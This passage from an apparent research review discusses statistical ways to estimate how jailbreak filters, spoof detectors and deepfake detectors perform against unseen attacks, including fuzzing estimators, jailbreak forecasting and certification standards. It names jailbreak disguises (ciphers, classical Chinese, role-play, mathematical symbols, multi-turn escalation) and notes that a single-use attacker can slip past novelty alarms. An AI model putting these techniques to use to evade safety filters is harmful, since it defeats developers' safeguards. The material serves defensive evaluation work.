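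The bound applies only to attacks from the same source as the test attacks, which attackers don't have to use. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the experts in Timm and colleagues' study found universal jailbreaks about 26 times as often as random search did with the same components. Even a precise estimate from random combinations would therefore have greatly underestimated how often an expert would find one.

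### The next class after thirteen

To estimate how a defense will do against a new class of attack, a tester has to count each class as one trial. The leave-one-out experiment by Liu and colleagues therefore provides 13 observations, however many video frames it used. The miss rates for the 13 spoof types, from lowest to highest, were 0.0%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.7%, 1.0%, 3.8%, 12.4%, 13.2%, 17.0%, 17.0%, 24.5%, 58.6% and 73.2%.

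The mean miss rate across the attack types is 17.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%. That interval is for the average over many types. An interval for a single new type must also allow for the differences between types, and the usual formula gives −36% to 70%. A miss rate can't be negative, and the detector already missed one type more than 70% of the time. The formula fails because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution, while most of these rates are low and two are very high.

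Ranking the types avoids that assumption. Suppose a fourteenth type is exchangeable with the others, meaning that nothing about it makes it more or less likely than they are to be the hardest. The chance that the detector misses it more often than all the others is then 1 in 14, or about 7%. The chance that its miss rate is above 58.6%, the second highest, is 2 in 14. Reducing the 7% to 1% would take 99 types, while the expanded version of this collection has 14. Ranks also put no limit on how much worse the new type could be. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the fourteenth type, since its detector could train on 13 types instead of 12.)

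An attacker can undermine this estimate by trying several new types of attack. If he invents *m* types, each exchangeable with the original 13, the chance that one of his is the hardest is m/(13 + m), which is 19% for three new types and 50% for thirteen. He can improve his chances by exploiting known weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' detector had trouble with fakes that leave real skin visible, so an attacker who knew this would start with makeup or a transparent material. Types chosen this way are not exchangeable with the original 13, so the formula no longer applies.

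Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a similar difficulty in judging a new program by the record of older ones. The record covers only a sample of programs, and the new program may not belong to the same population. Collecting more spoof types reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't show whether an attacker's next type comes from the same population as those collected.

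### Counting the classes seen once

Ecologists use how often they saw each species they found to estimate how many species they missed. One of their methods comes from British wartime codebreaking. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

Suppose a red team records 200 successful jailbreaks and sorts them into 40 classes. Twelve classes appear once and six appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success belongs to a new class is

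f₁/n = 12/200 = 6%,

where f₁ is the number of classes seen once and *n* is the number of successes. To see why, remove one of the 200 successes at random. There is a 12 in 200 chance that it was the only one of its class, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen just the other 199.

An estimator devised by the statistician Anne Chao gives the total number of classes. If S is the number found and f₂ the number seen twice, the estimate is about

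S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 40 + 144/12 = 52.

The red team has therefore missed about 12 classes. Chao's formula is designed to give a lower bound, and the true number may be much higher if some of the missing classes are far rarer than others. If there are only 12, they together account for the 6% of successes given by the Good–Turing estimate, or about one success in 200 each, on average.

Both estimates depend on how the team defines a class. If it counts every differently worded prompt as its own class, f₁ is 200 and the estimated chance of a new class is 100%. If it uses a few broad classes that each appear many times, f₁ and the estimated chance are both zero.

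*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that crash it. The equivalent of a species is a path, the route an input takes through the software's code. The table shows estimates from a fuzzing run on a program that reads images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
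| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The fuzzer had found no crashes. The first input to cause a crash would count as a new species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the program. The estimate can therefore help someone decide whether to keep testing. By the second day, the fuzzer took about 15 minutes to find one more path, compared with a minute and a half at the 12-hour mark.

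The 12-hour figures imply about 6,400 paths in total. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. The earlier estimate was apparently too high, even though the formula is meant to give a lower bound.

### How accurate the species estimates are

Böhme tested the estimates by running the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours each time. Nobody knows the true number of paths, so the reference value was itself an estimate, made at 100 hours. On four programs, the average estimate of the total came within 10% of that value in the first 12 hours. The other two, libxml2 and OpenSSL, took 48 hours. On libxml2, the fuzzer had found about 7,700 paths after 100 hours and about 10,800 after 800. On OpenSSL, the estimated share of paths found fell from 93.3% to 88.6% between 48 and 100 hours, because the estimated total grew faster than the number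 of paths found.

Estimates can also fail when discoveries level off and then jump, which is a more worrying failure for anyone estimating unknown attacks. In one of the ten runs on an image library, the fuzzer seemed to have found nearly everything at about 2,000 paths. After about 65 hours, the number jumped to about 2,500. This can happen when the fuzzer hits on a particular value that the program checks for and so reaches a new region of code. A new class of attack can have the same effect, as ScreenSpoof did in the LivDet competitions. The plateau in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, where new jailbreak skills seemed to be running out, could also end in a jump.

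The formulas also assume that each class keeps the same chance of turning up throughout the search. Many fuzzers violate this assumption by saving any input that reaches new code and generating more inputs from it. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises as the search goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this effect adaptive bias and proposes estimators that allow for it. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimators tend to be too low and identifies adaptive bias as a suspected cause. It also describes a planned test of a proposed remedy, which is to wait until the number of species seen once has fallen to the number seen twice.

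Red teams adapt too, and a small change in their behavior can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose the team in the example returns to the 12 jailbreak classes it has seen only once and succeeds a second time with each. It now has 212 successes and no class seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate drops from 6% to zero, and Chao's estimate drops from 52 classes to 40. By these estimates the search is complete, although the team has learned nothing about the classes it missed. A reinforcement-learning attacker that repeats whatever works would produce the same error automatically.

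Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose two checks. The first is to run the estimators on artificial programs whose true totals are known. The second is to count what the fuzzer finds in 15-minute blocks and then in one-hour blocks, since a reliable estimate shouldn't change much with block size. A red team could do the second check with its own records by counting the classes found each day and then each week.

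The methods have reached research on attacks against language models. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) cites work on both Good–Turing and Chao's estimators, but it studies attacks that get models to reveal text they were trained on, which turn up passages of text rather than classes of attack. To use the formulas on jailbreaks, a red team would have to record how often each class appeared. A total number of distinct attacks, such as Kwon and colleagues report, is not enough without the number seen once and the number seen twice.

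### Failures too rare to test for

A defense that faces many attacks needs a very low failure rate. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion requires three billion attacks without a single success.

Engineers of aircraft computers met this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over 1.1 million years, between failures. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

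Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in the failure rate of a program whose developers had removed six bugs. To reach the target, the developers would have had to remove 23, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. The exception is a system that rarely receives inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If it gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. This exception doesn't cover a filter on a busy chatbot, which receives inputs far more often.

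Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no initial opinion, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. The formula has the same form as the one for spoof types, where an attacker who tries as many new types as the testers did has an even chance of finding the hardest type. An observer who concludes from only 1,000 hours of testing that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must have believed in roughly those odds before the test began.

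Other evidence could justify a strong initial belief, but Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence usually adds little. If a development method has worked on all ten of its previous projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the next one at 11/12, or about 92%, which is far from the near-certainty an aircraft requires.

Later researchers have been somewhat more hopeful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, develop a way to derive cautious claims from an expert's stated confidence. Littlewood and Strigini, in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high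 dependability…* (2011), deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They also suggest that proofs and careful engineering are evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate.

The suggestion can make testing more informative. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a filter stops every attack of a certain kind, and think that if it doesn't, it lets through one in 100. If 300 independent attacks of that kind then fail, their confidence should rise to 99.5%. But if they think a faulty filter would let through one in a million, the same test leaves their confidence at almost exactly 90%. The test can rule out large faults but not small ones, so confidence that there are no small faults must come almost entirely from earlier evidence. For attacks nobody has thought of, it is hard to see what could provide that evidence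 except a proof that covers them.

Littlewood and Strigini add that faster computers have made very long tests practical, so other doubts now matter more, such as whether the program that checks the results is correct. The same doubt applies to a language model that judges jailbreaks. If it overlooks one harmful answer in 100, a million more tests won't correct the error.

### Forecasting from near misses

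The rule of three treats all failed attacks alike, but some come closer to success than others. A language model's answers vary at random, so a prompt it usually refuses may occasionally work. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's chance of working, which they call its elicitation probability. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among many more prompts.

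They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with *p*. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b,

and extend it to rarer prompts. The line implies that whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, so it has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives about −2.7 for the best of 10,000 prompts, which would work about once in 460 tries. The best of 100,000 would work about once in 60.

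The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation probabilities follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than generating and checking many answers.

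Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the most effective prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. Among misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict results for 90,000, 86% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

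A smaller, more realistic test involved generating many full answers to each prompt and looking for a key word from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the best prompt would work more than half the time. The method also did well at predicting whether any of 100,000 sets of background instructions would lead a model answering multiple-choice questions to choose options such as seeking power.

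These results are good for such a difficult task, and a developer can use the forecasts to anticipate failures that a small test has not yet produced. But Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in use come from the same source as the prompts in the test, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model. A language model wrote all the prompts about each substance, following similar instructions. If none of them hides its request in a code, for example, the highest scores can't be used to predict how well coded requests would work. The forecasts also don't cover an adaptive search like Nasr and colleagues', which improves its prompts instead of drawing more from the same source.

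### How far the estimates reach

The rule of three and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues mainly concern new instances of known attack classes, since they estimate what more attempts from the same source would achieve. Rankings across spoof types apply to unseen classes, as long as the new classes are collected in much the same way as the old ones.

The Good–Turing and Chao estimates come closest to measuring unknown attacks, because a search can find a class that nobody has thought of. A fuzzer, for example, can count a path that no programmer had imagined. If 6% of a red team's next successes would belong to new classes, some of those classes may be ones nobody has thought of. The estimate covers those attacks only if the same team would find them by continuing to search in the same way.

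The estimate covers only what the search can reach. Böhme compares a fuzzer's limits to those of a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. A fuzzer that generates only short inputs will never find a flaw that requires a long one, and that flaw doesn't affect the number of paths seen once.

Even for attack classes the red team could find, the estimate measures their share of the red team's successes, not of later attacks. A class that would account for one in 200 of the red team's successes could account for most real attacks within days of someone publishing it.

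## What deployed systems reveal

The builders and testers of a defense can learn about an unknown attack only from someone else, usually from records of attacks on systems in daily use. These records omit attacks that succeed without anyone noticing, which makes a defense look better than it is. They can also make it look worse, because when a filter blocks a new kind of attack along with thousands of ordinary ones, its operator may never realize that it was new. Operators seldom know how many attacks of either kind are missing from their records.

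### Zero-days in old antivirus records

A security company can find attacks it missed by searching its old records once it knows what to look for. The founding study of this kind dates from 2012 and used data from the antivirus company Symantec. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, describe the method:

1. Take software flaws from public databases, and use Symantec's catalog of threats to find the malware that exploits each one.
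2. Look up the digital fingerprints of all the files that Symantec's scanners have detected as that malware.
3. Search an older log of programs seen on customers' computers for the same fingerprints.
4. Count the flaw as a zero-day if a matching file appeared before the flaw became public.

Symantec's records came from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including some that nobody had known were zero-days. eWeek reported that the attacks began 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. The records contained traces of these attacks, but nobody could recognize them until the flaws became public.

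The method can't find an attack if the flaw it exploits is still secret, if Symantec never identified the malware, or if the file never reached a participating computer. The average of 312 days therefore covers only attacks that were eventually discovered. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 zero-day flaws, a collection of a kind researchers rarely have access to, and reports that such flaws can go undetected for years.

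### What the yearly counts omit

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a public patch was available, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

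Tarre (2026) notes in *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* that all the flaws counted for 2025 now have patches, so the count includes none that only attackers know about. Google also warns that its figures may change as past incidents come to light. Its earlier counts, given in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), were 75 for 2024 and 98 for 2023, and ten months later they had risen to 78 and 100. Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws, also limits its public list to "publicly known cases of detected zero-day exploits."

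An increase from 78 to 90 zero-days could mean that attackers used more of them or that investigators found more. The counts also measure flaws rather than attack classes, and attackers may exploit a new flaw with an old method. They also don't show how well any scanner works, because a scanner can sometimes recognize a malicious program whatever flaw let it in. Calculating a scanner's miss rate would require knowing how many attacks using new flaws it faced, including those it stopped.

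### Laboratory detectors and fakes from the internet

When a thief unlocks a phone with a photograph, researchers don't get a copy. Fake recordings on the internet are much easier to collect, but most are made to deceive people rather than sensors. An attacker can also feed a fake recording directly into a biometric system, which is called an injection attack.

*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller, Czempin and colleagues, 2022) trained 12 kinds of voice detector on the laboratory fakes of ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on recordings collected from the internet. The new set, In-the-Wild, has 17.2 hours of fake speech and 20.7 hours of real speech from 58 celebrities and politicians. The fakes came from clips openly presented as fake, such as "Donald Trump reads Star Wars." The detector with the lowest equal error rate in the laboratory test, 1.2%, had a rate of 37.2% on the internet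 recordings. The lowest rate on those recordings was 33.9%, and many detectors did no better than guessing.

Newer detectors seemed to have closed much of this gap until Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a new dataset in *ML-ITW*. The dataset has 28 hours of real and fake speech from 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven platforms. The table shows equal error rates for some of the detectors they compared.

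| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 (laboratory) | In-the-Wild (2022) | ML-ITW (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | 1.9% | 33.2% | 42.1% |
| ALLM4ADD | 0.4% | 27.0% | 43.7% |
| XLSR+AASIST | 0.15% | 7.3% | 49.4% |
| ML_SSLFG | 0.45% | 5.1% | 40.5% |

The last two detectors did well on one collection from the internet and hardly better than guessing on the next. A good result on real attacks from one period and source can therefore be as misleading as a good laboratory result.

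Images and video show similar drops. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, all flagged by people as possible fakes in 2024. They tested nine freely available detectors, whose AUCs fell from between 0.87 and 1.00 on their original test data to between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new collection, where guessing would give 0.5. The average drop was 48% for audio and 45% for images. They report 50% for video, but the scores they list for the three video detectors imply a drop of about 41%.

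The best commercial products did better, reaching 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. The collection as a whole may be harder to classify than the material a typical filter processes, since people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves.

### New fakes or new recording conditions?

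A detector can fail on fakes found online because their makers used new methods, or because the recordings were compressed, edited or made in noisy rooms. Only the failures caused by new methods concern new attack classes.

Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, split the increase in error into two parts. Let E(A→B) be the equal error rate of a detector trained on collection A and tested on collection B. If L is the laboratory collection and F is the one from the field, then

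E(L→F) − E(L→L) = [E(F→F) − E(L→L)] + [E(L→F) − E(F→F)].

The first bracket is the hardness gap, which is large if even a detector trained on the field fakes detects them poorly. The second is the difference gap, which is large if that detector does well on them but one trained in the laboratory does not.

On In-the-Wild, the error rates of four detectors rose by 30 to 78 percentage points, almost entirely because of the difference gap. This suggests that the fakes were unlike the ones in the training data rather than especially good. But In-the-Wild consists of short clips cut from longer recordings. If clips from the same recording were in both the training and test sets, the field-trained detectors had an easier task, and the hardness gap would look too small.

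The researchers also tested the detectors on the same kinds of laboratory fakes sent through telephone systems. This raised error rates by 11 to 21 points, even though the fakes used no new methods. The larger increase on In-the-Wild can't all be due to new methods, because its speakers and recording conditions also differed from the laboratory's.

Another result suggests that training on more kinds of fake isn't enough. Müller and colleagues retrained the detector that had done best on In-the-Wild, using all 19 kinds of fake in ASVspoof instead of six, and its error rate on In-the-Wild fell only from 33.9% to 33.1%. All 19 kinds were based on the same studio recordings of professional speakers.

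Language doesn't explain the failures on ML-ITW. ML_SSLFG had an error rate of 5.1% on In-the-Wild, which is entirely in English, but 45.0% on the English part of ML-ITW. Newer speech generators and the platforms' processing are both plausible causes. Li and colleagues labeled some clips as fake because the words were out of character for the speaker, so mislabeled clips may also have contributed.

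Researchers can separate the causes more cleanly by making the fakes themselves. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a set of 10,000 videos, about 70% of them made or altered by recent generators. They tested detectors on the same videos before and after simulating social media compression, so any change in the results came from compression alone.

The AUC of one detector, WaveRep, fell from 0.98 on an older benchmark to 0.93 on the new videos before compression. After five rounds of compression, it did little better than guessing. Skyra-RL's AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.63 with the change of generator and content, and by another 0.06 with compression. The two detectors therefore differed in whether new fakes or new conditions hurt them more. None of the 18 detectors in the study caught more than 15% of fakes when set to flag 1% of real videos.

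*Reality Perception Gap* used simulated compression rather than videos that people had shared. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) also found a large effect from simulated sharing, which reduced a score for recognizing fakes from 46.0% to 1.4%, averaged over five detectors. Compression can also make a detector look better than it is. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a large image benchmark.

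Chandra and colleagues looked for features shared by their detectors' mistakes. Two video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator. After retraining on part of the collection, that gap shrank to 5.4%, but the gap for videos with changes outside the face, such as an altered object or location, grew from 17.4% to 35.5%. Most of these detectors rely on the assumption that any manipulation is in the face, and retraining on a few more examples evidently didn't correct this.

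Background music reduced the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18%. Makers of fakes often add music, so it can be part of the attack as well as part of the recording conditions.

### Jailbreaks in live traffic

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) write in *Rapid Response* that attackers have publicly broken even leading jailbreak defenses within hours of release. As described earlier, the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak. But such incidents are weak evidence of how often a new class of jailbreak gets through a deployed filter.

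*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a continuous record from one security company, Sangfor, which sells a small language model that screens conversations with larger ones. Sangfor put a new version into service on March 30, 2026, and by June had identified 15 threats that required an update, at least one a week.

The paper describes six of the 15. Three disguise a harmful request by rewriting it in classical Chinese, putting it into a role-play, or expressing it in mathematical symbols. The other three are kinds of harmful content that the filter had not learned to recognize, including help with gambling and false claims about territorial sovereignty.

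These threats were new to the filter, but few if any were strictly unknown attacks. Researchers had published attacks of all three disguised kinds. Sangfor's staff also look for new techniques in research papers, security forums, customer complaints and their own red-team exercises. The record therefore mostly shows how long a known attack can be missing from a product's training data.

Sangfor also has an automatic alarm for categories of harm that nobody has named. It measures how far each conversation is in meaning from the ten most similar training examples and keeps the most distant conversations. Staff examine any cluster of at least 30 of these conversations. The alarm can find a category that staff had not thought of, but only if it is unlike the training data and appears in enough conversations, so an attacker who needs only one success may never set it off.

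### Measuring recovery instead of prevention

If new attacks are bound to get through, a developer can measure how quickly the defense recovers. Peng and colleagues built a test for this with six jailbreak strategies, such as hiding requests in a cipher or leading up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. They gave each defense a few successful examples of every strategy, let it adapt, and then attacked it with new examples.

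Their best method works as follows:

1. A language model studies one successful jailbreak and writes about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful goals.
2. The developer trains the input filter on the imitations and the original, together with harmless prompts.
3. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was before.

With one example of each strategy, this reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, averaged over three language models. It reduced the success rate of modified versions of the strategies, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, by 93.6%. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks in the two groups combined still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

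The modified attacks were still variants of attacks the defense had trained on, so the test measures how well a defense recovers from a known strategy, not how well it would resist a seventh. A recovery test should also include attacks that the update didn't target, because Tehabsim and colleagues found that adapting can weaken a defense against them.

Antivirus companies recover similarly when they capture a malicious file and send customers a signature for it. The closest equivalent in Peng and colleagues' study is a method that uses a language model to write text patterns matching known jailbreaks. Given one example of each attack strategy, this method reduced the success rate of attacks using the same strategies more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on modified attacks than the retrained filter did. Malware signatures also become less effective when an attacker alters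 a file. A measure of recovery must include false alarms too, because signatures can be too broad, as when a new Microsoft Defender rule flagged DigiCert's genuine certificates.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate both the discovery of new jailbreaks and the response to them. Their filter flags prompts that look unlike its training data, then learns from those prompts. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a standard filter.

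Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats and found that its novelty detector never reacted to two of them, both kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. AdaptiveGuard therefore never adapted to those two, even if it could have learned quickly from examples.

Sangfor's own system generates about 4,000 examples of each new threat, checks them, and keeps those that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some easier ones. It retrains the filter on these and on examples of earlier threats, and tests it on both before release. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The system handled 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

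### When recovery comes too late

Those 16 to 24 hours begin when staff confirm a threat, not when attackers first use it. Peng and colleagues' test also begins with a successful jailbreak already in the developer's hands. If attackers succeed *s* times a day, and the developer takes *D* days to notice and *R* days to respond, the number of successes before the update is

s(D + R).

If attackers succeed 50 times a day and defenders take ten days to notice and four more to respond, the attackers succeed 700 times. Responding in one day instead of four would reduce that to 550, only about a fifth fewer. If the jailbreak went unnoticed for 312 days, the average for the zero-day attacks Bilge and Dumitras studied, responding three days sooner would prevent about 1% of the successes.

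The number of successful attacks matters most when each does a little harm, as with spam or insults. Peng and colleagues warn that recovering after an attack may not be enough when a single harmful answer can do great damage. An antivirus company can help clean a computer after it is infected, but once a model has given someone instructions for making a weapon, its developer cannot take them back.

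Even for serious harm, recovery can help if an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the developer may notice in time to stop him. It can also help if people usually try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, such as getting the model to swear. But if an attacker finds a jailbreak privately and uses it once, for the one answer he needs, the developer has no earlier successful attack to learn from.

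## What standards, certificates and safety cases claim

Few buyers of face sensors or malware scanners can run large tests themselves, so they rely on certificates and published scores. These reduce a lot of evidence to one level or percentage, and often omit the conditions that matter most for unknown attacks.

### Why the spoofing standard distrusts averages

The introduction to ISO/IEC's standard for testing spoof detectors says it may be impossible to find a representative set of spoof types. It contrasts this with ordinary tests of face or fingerprint matching, where a well-chosen group of volunteers can represent the people who will use the system, and adding more volunteers shouldn't change the error rates much.

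Any material that can carry a fingerprint pattern could be used to make a fake finger. By varying the thickness, moisture, age and mixture of existing materials, a tester could easily define tens of thousands of spoof types. Testing them all properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the resulting error rates still "cannot be transferred to the next set of new materials."

Results also depend on the tester. If a fake succeeds 5% of the time, that proves only that it can succeed, because someone with more skill or practice might do better. Other laboratories may not be able to reproduce the figure, and even a slight change to the product's hardware or software can make the figure useless.

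The standard therefore has laboratories rate each spoof type separately. They summarize the results with the APCER of the most successful type within a stated attack potential, a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. An average can be misleading, as in the standard's ten-type example, where it was good even though one fake always worked.

Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, advises against two popular summary figures, the equal error rate and the half-total error rate, which is the mean of the APCER and BPCER. He recommends fixing the APCER of the worst spoof type at, say, 5% and reporting the BPCER at that setting. Much of the research on unseen spoofs still uses the two summary figures. For example, the 3.36% that Yusuf and colleagues reported for their face detector is the mean of the two kinds of error, averaged over 14 spoof types.

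### How evaluators score attack potential

The concept of attack potential comes from Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of computer products. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of a newer standard, covers injection attacks, which bypass the sensor. Its points system for rating attack potential is adapted from one for smart cards.

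Evaluators score the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it against a real target. For example, an expert might spend 20 working days building a tool that feeds a deepfake video into an identity-checking app, and a moderately skilled person might then be able to use the tool in half a day.

| Factor | Points for creating the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
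| Time | 6 (under 25 days) | 3 (under one day) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Access to the product | 0 (easy) | 0 (easy) |
| Access to the victim's face | 0 (photos online) | 0 (photos online) |
| Supervision during the attack | 0 (none) | 0 (none) |
| Total | 11 | 5 |

The attack scores 16, which makes it "basic". Scores of 20 to 29 are "enhanced basic", 30 to 39 "moderate", and 40 or more "high". An attack that scores below 10 gets no rating because it is so easy.

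The score can change over time even if the product doesn't. If the expert published the tool with simple instructions, a beginner might need less than an hour to prepare the attack and half a day to carry it out. The score would then drop from 16 to 3.

Attack potential measures effort rather than novelty, so an unknown attack can score low. The T-shirt attack on face recognition requires only a photograph, a printed shirt and a jacket. A detector might stop custom silicone masks, which Busch prices at more than $3,000, and still miss a cheap attack that nobody has thought of.

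### What the laboratories test

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies the biometric components of phones and other devices. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sorts spoof types into three levels. Level A attacks, such as showing the sensor a photograph from social media, take an unskilled person less than a day. Level B attacks, such as making a paper mask or a gelatin fingerprint, take up to a week and some proficiency. Level C includes silicone masks and 3D-printed faces.

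An accredited laboratory tests six Level A types and eight Level B types, but none from Level C. For each type, it makes a fake for each of 15 volunteers and presents each fake ten times. An attempt succeeds only if the fake gets past the spoof detector and matches the volunteer. The stricter certificate allows at most 10 of the 150 attempts with each type to succeed (7%), and the other allows at most 22 (15%). The Alliance also certifies systems that check identity remotely. These must meet the 7% limit for every type, and at most 84 of all 2,100 attempts may succeed.

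An early draft from 2018 was more lenient. It allowed some attack types to succeed almost half the time, as long as the success rate stayed below 20% for five of six Level A types and three of four Level B types.

Even under the current limits, an attacker has a reasonable chance of success. If a fake works 7% of the time, an attacker who gets five independent attempts has about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may also be higher than the measured one. Ten successes in 150 independent attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 11%, and repeated presentations of the same fake aren't fully independent. The Alliance requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be within the limit for false rejections, but it uses the raw count for spoofs.

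The laboratory must give the vendor the attack recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing." Four of the Level B types must suit the product's technology, so the test varies between products, but the vendor gets those recipes too. A vendor could train on every attack in the test, so the certificate is evidence only about known attack classes.

The list of attacks also depends on who writes it. The Alliance excludes the pressed molds that organizers of the LivDet competition mostly used before 2021, but it includes fingerprints cast from a mold printed on a transparent sheet, as in ScreenSpoof. An attack missing from LivDet's training data would therefore be routine in a FIDO laboratory. Busch dates the printing of lifted fingerprints on transparent slides to 1999. The Alliance updates its list as attackers' tools change, and added deepfake videos in 2023.

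The testing laboratory iBeta has its own levels, which iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) sets beside FIDO's.

| Test | Spoof types | Attempts | Successful attacks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO components, stricter certificate | 14 | 2,100 | 7% for each type |
| FIDO components, other certificate | 14 | 2,100 | 15% for each type |
| FIDO remote identity checks | 14 | 2,100 | 7% for each type and 4% overall |
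| iBeta Level 1 | 6 | 900 | None |
| iBeta Level 2 | 5 | 750 | 1% |

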